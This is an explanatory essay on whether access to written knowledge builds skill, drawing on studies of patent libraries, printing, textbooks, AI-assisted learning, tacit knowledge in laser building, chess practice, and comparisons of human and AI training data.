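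Librarians had to apply to join the programme, so they may have applied where they expected local invention to increase. Furman and colleagues can't rule this out, but they argue that a librarian would have had to predict both the exact year of the increase and the technologies in which it would occur. Patenting in the two sets of areas had been similar before the libraries opened.

Another possibility is that the libraries made it easier to get a patent without making anyone more inventive. An applicant has to show that an idea is new, and the libraries had search tools and trained staff to help with this. But the increase was largest in chemistry, where patents give particularly useful detail, and it came mainly from patents containing words that were new to the region but already used in patents elsewhere, which suggests that people were picking up ideas from other places. In an earlier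 version of the study, Furman and colleagues also found that the advantage disappeared after the internet arrived, as we would expect if it came from access. The estimate includes the effect of the staff's help, so it doesn't measure the effect of reading alone.

General public libraries seem to have had a smaller effect on inventors. The industrialist Andrew Carnegie paid for more than 1,500 of them across the United States between 1883 and 1919. Berkes and Nencka (2020), in *Knowledge Access*, estimate that patenting in towns that received one rose by 7% to 11% over the next 20 years. *Public Libraries*, a page by the library campaign group EveryLibrary, reports their finding as 10% to 12%.

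Berkes and Nencka compared towns that built a Carnegie library with towns that had qualified for a grant and applied for one but never built the library. This is much better than comparing towns that wanted a library with towns that didn't. But in a 2019 version of the paper, they explain that the towns without libraries had received preliminary approval and then turned Carnegie down. A council that refuses a free building may be short of money for its upkeep or unusually quarrelsome, and either could also hurt local business.

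The libraries had a modest effect on ordinary children. In *The Long-Run Effect of Public Libraries on Children*, Karger linked the grants to census records and found that children with access to a library stayed in school about five weeks (0.10 years) longer. As adults, they were less likely to do manual or factory work. Their wages were no higher, but their non-wage income was 4% higher.

In a randomised experiment on scientists, *Science Is Shaped by Wikipedia* (2018), Thompson and Hanley had articles written on chemistry topics that Wikipedia didn't yet cover, then put a random selection online and held the rest back. Later journal papers on the published topics moved closer to the wording of the articles than papers on the withheld topics did. Chemists were evidently reading Wikipedia and using it much as they would a review of their field. The experiment can't show that their chemistry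 improved, since a paper can borrow a good summary for its introduction without the research being any better.

### Printing presses and translated manuals

Evidence on whole economies is harder to interpret. In *Information Technology and Economic Change* (2011), Dittmar found that the populations of European cities that had a printing press before 1500 grew 60% faster over the following century than those of similar cities without one (for example, by 48% if the similar cities grew by 30%). The cities with presses hadn't been growing faster before the presses arrived.

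Printers might still have picked cities with good prospects, so Dittmar also used distance from Mainz, where Gutenberg had set up his press. Casting metal type was a closely guarded craft that spread outwards with the people who knew it, and cities near Mainz tended to get presses earlier for that reason. The estimates from this method also showed an effect of printing. (The technology that did most to spread written knowledge was itself, at first, mostly tacit.)

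City growth is only an indirect measure of skill, though. People may have moved to a printing city for its trade or its schools, and some of its growth may have come at the expense of its neighbours. Universities can raise local figures in the same way. Andrews found 45% more patenting in places that won a new American university than in the runners-up, but Furman and colleagues note that this gain came mainly from a denser population, not from any visible transfer of knowledge.

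*Codification, Technology Absorption, and the Globalization of the Industrial Revolution* (Juhász, Sakabe and Weinstein, 2024) looks more directly at what people could read. In the late nineteenth century, a mill owner could learn a great deal about machinery from books if he read English, French or German, but very little if he read only Japanese or Arabic. They found that only countries with access to a large body of technical writing shifted towards the industries with most to gain from patented technology. Japan's government had a huge number of technical works translated, and the shift appeared there only after Japanese readers had as much technical writing as Germans had in 1870.

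Meiji Japan was also building railways, schools and banks, and it employed many foreign engineers. Comparing industries within Japan controls for anything that helped them all equally, but foreign engineers may well have gone to the same industries that had the most to learn from patents. The study therefore makes a good case that countries needed texts they could read in order to catch up, but it doesn't show that texts would have been enough without people who could demonstrate the machines.

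### Textbooks, laptops and Wikipedia for pupils

Giving schools or households access to information often has little effect on pupils. In *Many Children Left Behind?*, Glewwe, Kremer and Moulin (2009) studied a charity's programme that gave official textbooks to rural primary schools in Kenya. Researchers had chosen the schools at random, so the schools without books were a fair comparison. The books didn't raise the average pupil's test scores. They helped pupils who were already doing well, but not the rest, many of whom couldn't read the books, which were in English, most pupils' third language.

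One curriculum and one set of books aren't enough to establish what textbooks do in general. The results might have been very different if the books had been in a language the children spoke at home. But the study does show that giving children books doesn't necessarily give them access to the contents.

*Do Children Benefit from Internet Access?* (Malamud and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment in Peru in which randomly chosen children were given a laptop with a fast internet connection at home. They were compared with children who received only the laptop and children who received neither. The connected children became better at using the internet. They did no better in mathematics or reading, and their school grades and cognitive test scores didn't change significantly either. A small gain is still possible, but a large one would probably have shown up in at least one of these measures.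 The children could use the connection for games and videos as well as lessons, so much of their use may have had nothing to do with school.

Derksen and colleagues (2022), in *Restricted Access*, removed that distraction by giving randomly selected pupils at boarding schools in Malawi an internet connection that reached only Wikipedia. The pupils read a great deal of it, and their English exam scores rose by 0.10 standard deviations, which would move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. Low achievers gained 0.20 standard deviations in English and 0.14 in biology. The comparison pupils lived in the same schools and may have heard some of what the others had read, in which case the true effect is a little larger.

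These are small to moderate gains from a very cheap addition. More general programmes have a mixed record. Contractor and Reyes (2026) review earlier research in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* and report that simply giving pupils more computers and internet connections has not consistently raised achievement.

### Who profits from a text

Patenting rates and average test scores measure different things, so an 18% increase in patenting and a zero effect on Kenyan test scores conflict less than they appear to. A patent library can add 3.2 patents a year for every 100,000 people by helping only a handful of them, which would hardly change the whole town's average score on a test. A school trial averages over every pupil, including those who never open the book. Karger's results suggest that the same kind of institution can show both patterns, since libraries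 associated with more patenting made no difference to the average child's later wages.

The remaining contrast arises because a text helps people who can already read it, want what it contains and are able to use it. The biochemist waiting for her German journal had spent years learning the subject, knew which article she needed, and had a laboratory where she could use it. Kenyan pupils with English textbooks often could not read them. Many of the Peruvian children could presumably read well enough but had little reason to look up arithmetic when they could play a game.

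Texts helped the strongest readers most in Kenya and, in absolute terms, among the scientists. In Malawi the weaker pupils gained more, probably because they were in secondary school and already knew enough English to get through an encyclopaedia article. Readers below a certain level of skill therefore seem to get nothing from a text, while those well above it may already know most of the contents. The people with most to gain are in between, at a level that depends on how difficult the text is.

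A journal of new research is an exception, because hardly anyone already knows what is in it. Even a scientist at the top of her field can learn from a discovery made last month in another country, which may be why the most productive people lost so much in 1914.

This evidence fits the accumulated-knowledge hypothesis better than the alternative, but the hypothesis needs qualifying. Access to what others have written makes a large difference to people who already have the skill to use it, and they acquired much of that skill through teaching and practice. The studies can't show how an able scientist would do with no literature, because even the biochemists of 1917 could still draw on what they had read before the war.

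### Learning from AI answers

A chatbot might let more people learn from difficult texts, since it can put them into simpler words or the reader's own language. But readers can also leave the thinking to it, so trials of learning from AI should measure how well people do with the tool separately from what they still know without it.

In *Learning With AI Falls Short Compared to Old-Fashioned Web Search*, Melumad describes seven studies, conducted with Jin Ho Yun, that involved more than 10,000 people. In most of them, participants learned about a practical topic, such as growing a vegetable garden, either from a chatbot or by following links from a Google search. They could take as long as they liked. Then they wrote advice for a friend based on what they had learned.

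People who had used the chatbot felt they had learned less, and they put less effort into the advice they wrote. Their advice was shorter and more generic, with fewer facts. Readers who didn't know which tool the writers had used found it less helpful and were less inclined to follow it.

Melumad and Yun tested whether the difference arose only because a chatbot's answer contained less varied information than a page of links. The difference remained in a study where both groups saw the same facts, and in another where everyone used Google but some people learned from its AI-written summary. Adding links to the chatbot's answers didn't help, because people who already had a summary weren't motivated to open the sources.

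Melumad's explanation is that people build a deeper understanding when they have to find and combine the information themselves. That is plausible, but these studies measured what people wrote and didn't test what they knew. Somebody who makes less effort will write a shorter note even if they know just as much. People also wrote straight after searching, so the studies show little about what they remember later.

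Contractor and Reyes got a more favourable result by testing memory directly. They gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. All the students received an introductory text and could use the web. Half could also use AI, and about 70% of those did. The students then took a test without help. A week later they took another test and wrote another essay, again without help. Nobody had told them to expect a second round of questions.

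The students without AI went from 31% to 56% correct during the study session. Those with access to AI ended 7.2 percentage points higher, so AI added a little over a quarter to the gain from ordinary study. A week later their lead was 3.9 points. In standard deviations, the lead fell from 0.28 to 0.21, and the later figure is just short of statistical significance by the usual standard.

More students in the AI group broke the rules on the first test. Leaving out those who later admitted it reduces the group's lead from 0.28 to 0.15, and the smaller figure is probably more reliable. No one broke the rules in the second session.

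Contractor and Reyes found from the conversation logs that the students had used AI in very different ways. The table shows how many standard deviations each group was ahead of the students without AI.

| How students used AI | Share of AI users | Essay with AI available | Unaided essay a week later | Unaided test the same day | Unaided test a week later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **To explain things** | 61% | +0.09 | +0.23 | +0.34 | +0.24 |
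| **Both** | 27% | +0.89 | +0.25 | +0.58 | +0.28 |
| **To do the work** | 9% | +1.50 | −0.14 | +0.29 | −0.24 |
| **Everyone allowed AI** | – | +0.34 | +0.24 | +0.28 | +0.21 |

Students who had AI write for them handed in by far the best essays, but a week later they had no advantage. Those who asked it only for explanations handed in ordinary essays and seem to have kept most of what they gained. Ranking the groups by their first essays would therefore give nearly the opposite order to ranking them by what they retained.

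Only about seven people make up the 9% of AI users. Users also chose how to use the tool, and students who had it write their essays may have cared less about the subject to begin with. The groups are also hard to define. In a July 2026 version of the paper, Contractor and Reyes put 32% of users in the group that had AI do the work, and estimated that 76% of the gain on the first test lasted a week. In the October revision, they lowered the second estimate to 54%.

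Other trials, with more people and better controls, support the general pattern. Contractor and Reyes found six that randomly steered some learners towards using AI as a tutor, for instance by having it withhold answers. In four of them, the steered learners scored between 0.13 and 0.78 standard deviations higher on later tests. The other two found no clear benefit. Across 14 other studies of AI and learning, test scores rose by an average of 0.19 standard deviations. Individual results vary a lot. In a trial by Shen and Tamkin, programmers who learned a new software library with an AI assistant did substantially worse on an unaided test.

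The two main sets of experiments conflict less than they appear to. Melumad and Yun's participants used AI instead of reading web pages, and could stop as soon as they had an answer. Contractor and Reyes's students had AI as well as web pages, and on average they studied for about as long with AI as without it. Those with AI spent less of that time writing and more of it reading and searching. People probably learn less from an AI answer when it replaces their reading and more when it gives them time or help to read, but no single trial has yet varied both.

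The students who had to work without AI overestimated how much it would have helped them. At the end of the study, they guessed it would have raised their score on the second test by 25.5 percentage points, more than six times the measured effect. Those who had been allowed to use it guessed 3.0 points.

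## What reading does not supply

Most of those trials measured learning with essays and tests, which suit knowledge that people can write down. Building a working machine, keeping cells alive or winning a chess game requires more. Someone with every relevant text may still fail because part of the skill is tacit, because she hasn't practised enough, or because she lacks background understanding that the author took for granted. More reading could supply the missing background, but it can't replace practice, and it can supply tacit knowledge only if somebody first puts it into words.

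### Copying a laser

In early 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA laser, a gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure. Nobody else had got much beyond half that pressure. The laser was neither large nor very expensive, with equipment costing between £500 and £2,000, and a physicist who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days. By the summer of 1971, seven British laboratories had built one or were trying to. For *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) interviewed scientists at all seven, and later at five North American laboratories that had helped to pass the technique on.

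Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working TEA laser from written sources alone, including unpublished reports, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned one that already had a working laser, or had sent people to work there. Twice, scientists tried to learn from somebody who had all the details but had never built the laser, and they failed.

He might have missed a laboratory that built a working laser from journals alone, because he found laboratories mainly by asking each one who else was building a laser. He also wrote to every physics department in the country, checked grant applications and searched for papers that cited the original work. These checks turned up nobody new, but the best of them found only four of the seven laboratories he already knew about, so he could have missed an eighth.

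Physicists deliberately left some information out of the articles. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that a published article always contains enough to show that you have done something, but never enough to let anyone else do it. Other physicists answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing. This information wasn't tacit, and the physicists could have included it in the articles.

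In other cases the builders themselves didn't know what mattered. One laser's success depended on the inductance of its transformer, an electrical property that physicists then thought insignificant. Some builders also overestimated how precisely the electrodes had to be made. One laboratory passed on equations for their shape, along with the impression that they needed very precise machining, and another laboratory found them impossible to make. A third had filed its electrodes roughly to shape from templates, and an American laboratory had used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both kinds worked. Collins thinks the British laboratories could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000 by talking to each other.

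Better documents might have been enough. Collins says the early articles were mainly meant to establish who had been first. He mentions a later one with scale drawings, part numbers and instructions for making a special tool. An American university was trying to build a laser from it when he wrote, and he didn't yet know whether the attempt would succeed. The university's scientists had begun by phoning the people who wrote the article to check the tolerances. Phone calls had helped other laboratories too, and they convey only words, so somebody could presumably have written down at least some of the missing knowledge. The study is therefore strong evidence about what physicists could learn from the articles they had, but weaker evidence about what writing can convey.

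No document could have explained everything, because nobody fully understood the laser. One of its developers had four contradictory theories of how it worked. A British group built what looked like an exact copy of a working laser, couldn't get it to run and gave up. Some of the knowledge these people needed didn't exist yet, and they could get it only by experiment.

Collins admits that he chose a favourable case, because the field was so new that scientists hadn't picked up its unwritten skills during their training. Collins (2001) cites research that found tacit knowledge in several other fields, including nuclear weapons development and veterinary surgery.

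### Half an hour with the web

Answering a multiple-choice question requires no manual skill, so a lack of it can't explain a wrong answer. GPQA, which Rein and colleagues released in 2023, has 448 four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Experts wrote them to be "Google-proof". According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), people with or working towards a PhD in the relevant field got 65% right, or 74% after discounting problems they later identified. Highly skilled people from outside the field got 34%, although they could use the web freely and spent more than 30 minutes on average.

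The gap is wider than it looks, because blind guessing would give 25%. If people either know an answer or guess at random, the share they know is:

(score − 25%) ÷ 75%

That comes to 12% for the non-experts and 53% for the experts.

The non-experts probably lacked background understanding. To look something up, a person has to recognise what the question depends on, choose the right search terms and judge whether a page applies. The experts had learned to do this over years of study, which included a lot of reading as well as practice at solving problems. Their advantage shows that half an hour of reading doesn't replace a long education, but it doesn't rule out that their expertise could have come from texts.

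The question writers also tried to write questions that a search wouldn't answer, so the gap should be smaller on more typical questions. A large gap was inevitable on GPQA Diamond, the hardest 198 questions, because the selection kept only questions that both experts answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. GPT-4 scored 39% on this subset when the benchmark came out, and leading AI systems now score in the nineties. Those systems have trained on far more text than anyone could read, so their scores aren't evidence of how well a person could do with a web browser.

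### Novices in a biology laboratory

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave people practice as well as access to text. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, worked in a fully equipped laboratory in Massachusetts for up to 39 four-hour sessions. They had unlimited attempts at a set of tasks, three of which formed the core sequence. Everyone had safety training and a four-hour introduction to language models, but nobody taught them how to do the tasks.

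The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet without AI and 77 to use both the internet and leading language models. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| **Completed the core sequence** | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) |
| **What the researchers had assumed when planning** | 18.8% | 40.4% |
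| **What experts and skilled forecasters had predicted** | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| **Succeeded at cell culture, one of the core tasks** | 55.3% | 68.8% |

The two groups differed by one completion. The 95% interval for the ratio of their completion rates is 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have reduced the completion rate by about three quarters or more than doubled it. With so few people finishing, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

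Other results suggest a modest benefit. The group with language models was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. An analysis combining all the tasks estimated that the models made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, though the interval of 0.74 to 2.62 is also consistent with no benefit. The difference in cell culture fell just short of statistical significance. The models dated from mid-2025, so the trial is weak evidence of how much later models would help.

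More than nine in ten people in both groups failed to complete the sequence, despite eight weeks of practice and access to the internet. What they lacked seems to have varied between tasks. More than half of the internet-only group managed cell culture without a mentor, although it was expected to be hard because people usually learn it from one. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. A video can show a technique that nobody has put into words, so some tacit knowledge may be easier to record than to write down. Learners who can try as often as they like may be able to work out what the video leaves out.

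In another core task, the models often gave wrong technical details. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may lack the background understanding to recognise a wrong answer or ask a good follow-up question. People who used the models more didn't do better at cell culture, the only task with enough successes to check. Over the eight weeks, the people with models came to think the models helped less than they had first believed, while those without them grew more convinced that models would have helped.

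The trial had no group with a human teacher, so it can't show how many people would have completed the sequence with a good mentor. It also can't separate lack of skill from lack of time, because some who failed might have succeeded with another eight weeks.

### Study and play in chess

Chess requires no manual skill and has an enormous literature, so reading ought to take a player a long way. The Elo rating, which is based on results against other rated players, measures chess skill well. A rating of 2200 is roughly master level.

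In *The role of deliberate practice in chess expertise*, Charness, Tuffiash and colleagues (2005) asked two samples of tournament players, of 239 and 180 people, how much time they had spent on different chess activities. Serious solitary study, tournament play and formal instruction were all associated with higher ratings, and solitary study was the strongest predictor. Grandmasters had spent about 5,000 hours studying alone during their first decade of serious play, nearly five times as much as intermediate players. Burgoyne (2019), who reanalysed the data, notes that the samples were very large for research on expertise.

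Studying alone involves more than reading, though. A player who covers up a grandmaster's next move, picks one herself and then checks the book is practising with feedback from the book. The result is therefore better evidence for combining reading with practice than for reading by itself.

In a survey of 104 players in Argentina, Gobet and Campitelli (2007), in *The Role of Domain-Specific Practice, Handedness and Starting Age in Chess*, found almost the reverse. Hours spent practising with other people (including tournament games) and having had a coach were the significant predictors of a player's rating, and solitary practice was not. Their equation for the national rating is:

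rating = 946 + 243 × log₁₀(hours of group practice) + 168 if the player has ever had a coach

Ten times as much group practice is associated with 243 more points. Having had a coach is associated with 168 more points, as much as multiplying group practice by nearly five (10^(168/243) is 4.9). But good players may find it easier to attract coaches.

The two studies disagree less than these results suggest. In the Argentine study, solitary and group practice each correlated with ratings when considered separately, and the difference between the two correlations was small enough to be due to chance. Players who do a lot of one probably do a lot of the other, which makes it hard to separate the effects of the two kinds of practice.

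*Not All Practice Is Created Equal*, published in June 2026, used time-stamped records instead of players' memories. The records covered 44,213 players on Chess.com, who spent more than 90% of their time there playing games. Activities designed for improvement were associated with 3.61 times as much learning per hour as playing games. Because these players studied so little, the result doesn't mean that a player should give up games. An extra hour of study might be worth much less to someone who hardly ever played.

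### Why hours of practice don't settle the cause

Gobet and Campitelli also worked out how long 34 of their players had practised before reaching master level. The fastest and slowest players may differ from row to row.

| Hours before reaching master level | Fastest | Average | Slowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alone** | 728 | 4,325 | 16,120 |
| **With others** | 1,612 | 6,727 | 14,196 |
| **Total** | 3,016 | 11,053 | 23,608 |

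The slowest player to become a master needed nearly eight times as many hours of practice as the fastest, and some players had practised for more than 25,000 hours without becoming masters. Campitelli had noticed such differences as a player and coach. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Deliberate Practice*, he says that many people reached much higher levels than he did with much less practice.

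Research Live's *10,000 hours to genius theory questioned* reports that deliberate practice accounted for 34% of the variation in chess skill across six studies with more than 1,000 players. This doesn't show that practice causes 34% of skill, because players who learn quickly may choose to practise more. Suppose two girls each practise chess for 200 hours in their first year. One learns quickly, enjoys winning and practises for 800 hours a year from then on. The other keeps losing and stays at 200. After ten years they have practised for 7,400 and 2,000 hours, and the first girl is much stronger. Some of her advantage comes from the extra hours, but some was there beforehand and led her to practise more.

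There is some evidence of such early differences. According to Mempowered, players who became titled masters had practised for as many hours in their first three serious years as players who didn't, but the two groups' ratings differed. The masters may have been more talented or practised better. Starting age is another possible cause. In Argentina, about one in four players who took chess seriously by age 12 became an international master or grandmaster, compared with one in 55 of those who started later. Children may learn chess more easily, but a child who starts early may also have a parent who plays well or a good club nearby.

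Poor memory, by contrast, makes practice look less important than it is. Players had to estimate their hours over many years. If their errors are random and 80% (an invented figure) of the variation in their estimates reflects real differences in practice, accurate records would raise the 34% to 34 ÷ 0.8, or about 43%.

Following players over time helps show which came first. Neuroscience News' *Researchers investigate how important intelligence and practice are in chess* describes a study that tracked players throughout their careers and found that intelligence and practice both helped them gain skill and keep it. But those players chose how much to practise. Researchers can't randomly assign people to 10,000 hours of chess the way they can assign children to a science lesson, as in the schooling experiments.

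### Chess computers and younger grandmasters

Chess computers went on sale in Western Europe in 1977 but became widely available in the Soviet Union only after 1989, which created a natural experiment. *Training with AI* (Gaessler and Piezunka, 2023) compared players in the two regions. In a working version of the study, which covered 1.6 million games, Western players improved relative to Soviet players after 1977, and Soviet players began to catch up after 1989.

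Much else changed in the Soviet Union around 1989, but some details of the results suggest that chess computers caused the improvement. Early chess computers were better opponents for someone playing white, and players improved more with white than with black. Only players weaker than the computers of the time benefited. Those with few chess events nearby, who presumably had trouble finding opponents, gained the most.

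These players could already read chess books, so a practice partner evidently taught them something the books didn't. Gaessler and Piezunka argue that books can't cover every situation and that a small departure from a known position may call for a completely different move. But computers don't blunder from tiredness, and players who trained with them became worse at exploiting human opponents' blunders. The published version, with a smaller sample of over 20,000 players, also found that chess computers improved people's play but were an imperfect substitute for human partners.

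Later tools combined study with practice. Databases gave players large collections of past games, and engines (programs that play and analyse chess) gave them strong opponents that could also check their ideas. *Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024) traces the record for the youngest grandmaster, which Bobby Fischer set in 1958 at 15 years and 6 months. It stood until 1991 and had fallen to 12 years and 7 months by 2002. In 2021 Abhimanyu Mishra lowered it to 12 years and 4 months.

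A record depends on one exceptional child, and it tends to fall when more children take up chess seriously, even if nobody learns any faster. The average age of the top 100 players is less sensitive to this. It fell from 36 in 1970 to 27 in 2010, but was back up to 33 in 2021, according to Evidently's *Are chess players getting younger?*

Studies of chess players' moves give mixed support to the idea that computers sped up learning. An analysis of more than 24,000 professional games, which Scimex summarises, found that play improved most steeply in the 1990s, when engines spread to home computers. Bilalić and colleagues examined 11.6 million decisions by elite players and found mostly steady improvement over four decades. Only the youngest top players improved markedly in the late 1990s. Databases, engines and the internet were all spreading then, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement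 came from better access to knowledge and how much from better practice. The much stronger engines of the late 2010s, which use neural networks, had not made a significant difference to the best players.

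## How much experience people and AI systems need

The Argentine chess players who became masters had practised for about 11,000 hours on average. Developers routinely give AI systems more experience than a person could collect in many lifetimes. Forecasters disagree about whether people need less experience because the brain has a better way of learning or because people already know so much.

### Words and miles

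The usual comparison is between the number of words a person takes in and the amount of text a language model learns from. Dwarkesh Patel assumes in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2026) that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour, or about 200 million by adulthood. Leading language models learn from tens or hundreds of trillions of tokens, which are words or parts of words. *Dissolving the Deep Learning Sample Efficiency Gap*, a 2026 LessWrong forum post, lists totals for open models, from about 15 trillion tokens for DeepSeek-V3 to 40 trillion for Llama 4 Scout.

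The post also compares a learner driver's 30 hours of practice with the distances that self-driving systems have covered. Waymo's driverless cars have driven about 200 million miles, and Tesla owners have driven 10 billion miles while supervising the company's software as it steered. The table assumes an average speed of 30 miles an hour and 16 waking hours a day.

| | Person | AI system | AI ÷ person |
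|---|---|---|---|
| **Language** | 200 million words | 15 to 40 trillion tokens | 75,000 to 200,000 |
| **Driving practice, Waymo** | 900 miles | 200 million miles | 220,000 |
| **Driving practice, Tesla** | 900 miles | 10 billion miles | 11 million |
| **All waking hours to age 16, Waymo** | 93,000 hours | 6.7 million hours | 70 |
| **All waking hours to age 16, Tesla** | 93,000 hours | 330 million hours | 3,600 |

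Patel says that AI systems need at least 1,000 to 10,000 times as much experience as a teenager to learn to drive, even if the teenager's whole life counts as training. Tesla's total mileage fits that estimate, but Waymo's mileage on real roads does not, although Waymo also trains its software on billions of simulated miles. Fleet mileage is a loose measure of training data because many of the miles come from cars that could already drive.

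Robots show a similar gap. People can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm by remote control within hours, according to Patel. Developers have collected millions of hours of remote-control demonstrations, but robots still can't carry out complex, open-ended tasks.

### Counting what people see

Children also learn from what they see, and counting this can reverse the ratio. The LessWrong post estimates that each eye has a million nerve fibres carrying about 10 bits a second. It adds only a fifth for the second eye, because both eyes see nearly the same scene. Over the 200 million seconds that a child is awake before the age of 12, that makes:

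1,000,000 × 10 × 1.2 × 200,000,000 = 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits

At 4 bits a token, 40 trillion tokens hold about 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits. By this count, a 12-year-old has received 15 times as much data as a leading language model was trained on.

This comparison overstates how much information the child receives. The figure of 4 bits per token excludes the predictable part of the text, whereas the figure for the eye, which comes from guinea pigs, still includes a lot of repetition. By this method, a child who stares at a bedroom wall for an hour receives 43 billion bits, but learns almost nothing. Patel puts a person's total, senses included, at only tens to hundreds of billions of tokens. At 4 bits per token, the post's total for vision alone would be 600 trillion tokens. Patel doesn't explain how he reached his estimate, but one that removed most of the repetition could easily be thousands of times lower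 than the post's.

Patel doubts that sensory data matters much, because blind and deaf people are just as intelligent as everyone else. He adds that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million words, though he gives no count. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, made a similar point in the comments on the LessWrong post. He thinks people who are both deaf and blind should appear on the same charts as sighted people and language models.

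The strength of this reply depends on how much data the other senses supply. Byrnes recalls, without having checked, that vision provides over 99% of the brain's sensory data, and vision and hearing together over 99.5%. On the post's scale, a language model's text would then contain at least 7 times as much data as a blind child receives, and at least 13 times as much as a deafblind child receives. The child would still be learning from less data than the model, but by a factor far below 200,000. By the post's own guess, the other senses together provide about as much data as vision, in which case even a blind child receives more than the model.

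The example of blind people is good evidence that intelligence doesn't depend on huge amounts of visual data, but it doesn't show that words are the only experience we should count. Neither Patel nor Byrnes cites studies of how blind or deafblind people learn. A blind child also chooses what to touch and whom to ask. Another commenter on the post considers this an important advantage because people can look for information they lack, while a language model in pretraining gets whatever text comes next.

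### Would larger models close the gap?

Larger models need less data to reach the same level of performance, so size might explain part of the difference. The brain has 100 to 150 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells. Patel estimates that leading language models have roughly 5 trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. If a synapse does about as much as a parameter, models would have to grow 20- to 30-fold to match the brain's size.

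Patel argues that this wouldn't be nearly enough. He relies on a formula that Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) fitted to the results of training language models of many sizes, in a paper usually called "Chinchilla" after one of the models:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both, and the other letters are constants.

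The computing power needed for training is roughly proportional to N × D. If a developer increases N by 1% and reduces D by 1%, the computing power stays about the same. The parameter term, A/N^α, falls by α per cent, and the data term, B/D^β, rises by β per cent. At the best split between the two, these changes cancel out:

α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

The parameter term is therefore β/α times the data term. With Hoffmann and colleagues' values of α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, this ratio is 0.82.

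Unlimited parameters would reduce the parameter term to zero. The data term could then rise from 0.100 to 0.182 without making the total loss any worse. Because this term depends on D^β, the amount of data needed falls by a factor of:

(1 + β/α)^(1/β) = 1.82^3.57 ≈ 8.5

That is the factor of about ten in Patel's essay. A model that now needs 15 trillion tokens would still need nearly 1.8 trillion, about 9,000 times as many as a person hears and reads by adulthood.

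The conclusion doesn't depend much on the exact constants. Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) corrected the original fit and got an α of about 0.35 and a β of about 0.37, which reduce the factor to 7. Whatever the value of β, the factor can't exceed e^(1/α), which is 19 when α is 0.34. For the factor to reach 1,000, α would have to be below 0.145.

Developers often train a model on more text than the best split requires, so that it can be small and cheap to run. This makes the factor larger, and with ten times the best amount of text it is 29. The factor could be larger still for self-driving cars, whose software has to fit on a small computer. According to the LessWrong post, Tesla's current hardware has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion compact parameters, and this limit is probably the main reason self-driving systems need so much data.

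The formula can't show that Patel is right to conclude that people must be on a different scaling curve from language models, though he may be. It doesn't describe people. It measures how well a model predicts the next token, and the post points out that even the language models of 2022 were better at this than people are. A person who has read for a lifetime never reaches the same loss, so the ratio between the data people and models need to reach it can't be computed. The formula also describes only one way of training. It shows that adding parameters to models trained this way won't make them learn from 200 million words, but a different training method could have different constants.

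### Priors and unused methods

The LessWrong post argues that most of the gap comes from unfair comparisons and that familiar methods could close much of the rest. Its first explanation is prior knowledge. A teenager who learns to drive in 30 hours has spent nearly two decades learning how objects, people and her own body behave. People learn slowly without such knowledge, as Dubey and colleagues found when they disguised the objects in a platform game. Language models also learn quickly once they have good prior knowledge, and can often pick up an unfamiliar notation from a single example.

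In reply to people who count evolution as part of our training, Patel points out that the human genome holds only about 3 gigabytes, while a leading model takes up terabytes. Evolution may have found a good way of learning, but it can't have stored that much learned detail. His second reply is stronger because it concerns models that already have a prior. An educated person can learn another programming language without a hundred professors, but developers still pay hundreds of experts to write examples and marking schemes for each skill they want a model to have. A model may then attempt a single task hundreds or thousands of times during reinforcement learning. However, these figures describe how developers train models now, and developers have had little reason to use less data when they could afford more.

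The post's second explanation is that language models don't learn from imagined practice. Some reinforcement learning programs build a world model, which predicts the result of each possible action, and use it to plan or to train on imagined attempts. Dreamer learned to find diamonds in Minecraft partly this way. Language models learn a lot about how the world works from text, but developers don't yet have a general way to use that knowledge for imagined practice.

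Thirdly, the post lists training methods that get more out of each document:

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| **Reading the same text up to four times** | Almost as good as four times as much new text |
| **Starting with computer-generated patterns that follow hidden rules** | Language training then goes 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast |
| **Writing new documents based on pairs of related ones** | Up to 60% of the benefit of having 20 times as much original text |

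These gains are small next to a 75,000-fold or larger gap. Suppose that 60% of the benefit of 20 times as much text is worth about 6 times as much text. If all three gains multiplied together and the model also had unlimited parameters, it would need about 300 times less text (4 × 1.5 × 6 × 8.5), but nobody has shown that the gains multiply. The post's case therefore depends mainly on priors and sensory experience, which are the hardest parts of the comparison to measure.

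Most of these methods reduce the data needed by using more computing power. The post therefore rejects Byrnes's guess that one gaming graphics card would be enough to train a human-level AI from scratch. It also rejects the view of Yarrow Bouchard, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, that such AI must be far off because nobody knows how to close the gap.

### Byrnes's objections

Byrnes agrees that it is unfair to compare 30 hours of lessons with a fleet's total mileage. He proposes a fairer test, in which a general-purpose learning program spends the equivalent of 18 years exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading, and then gets 30 hours in a real car. He says that no existing program would then drive as well as a person, because if one could, somebody would have used it instead of doing the much harder work that Waymo and Tesla did.

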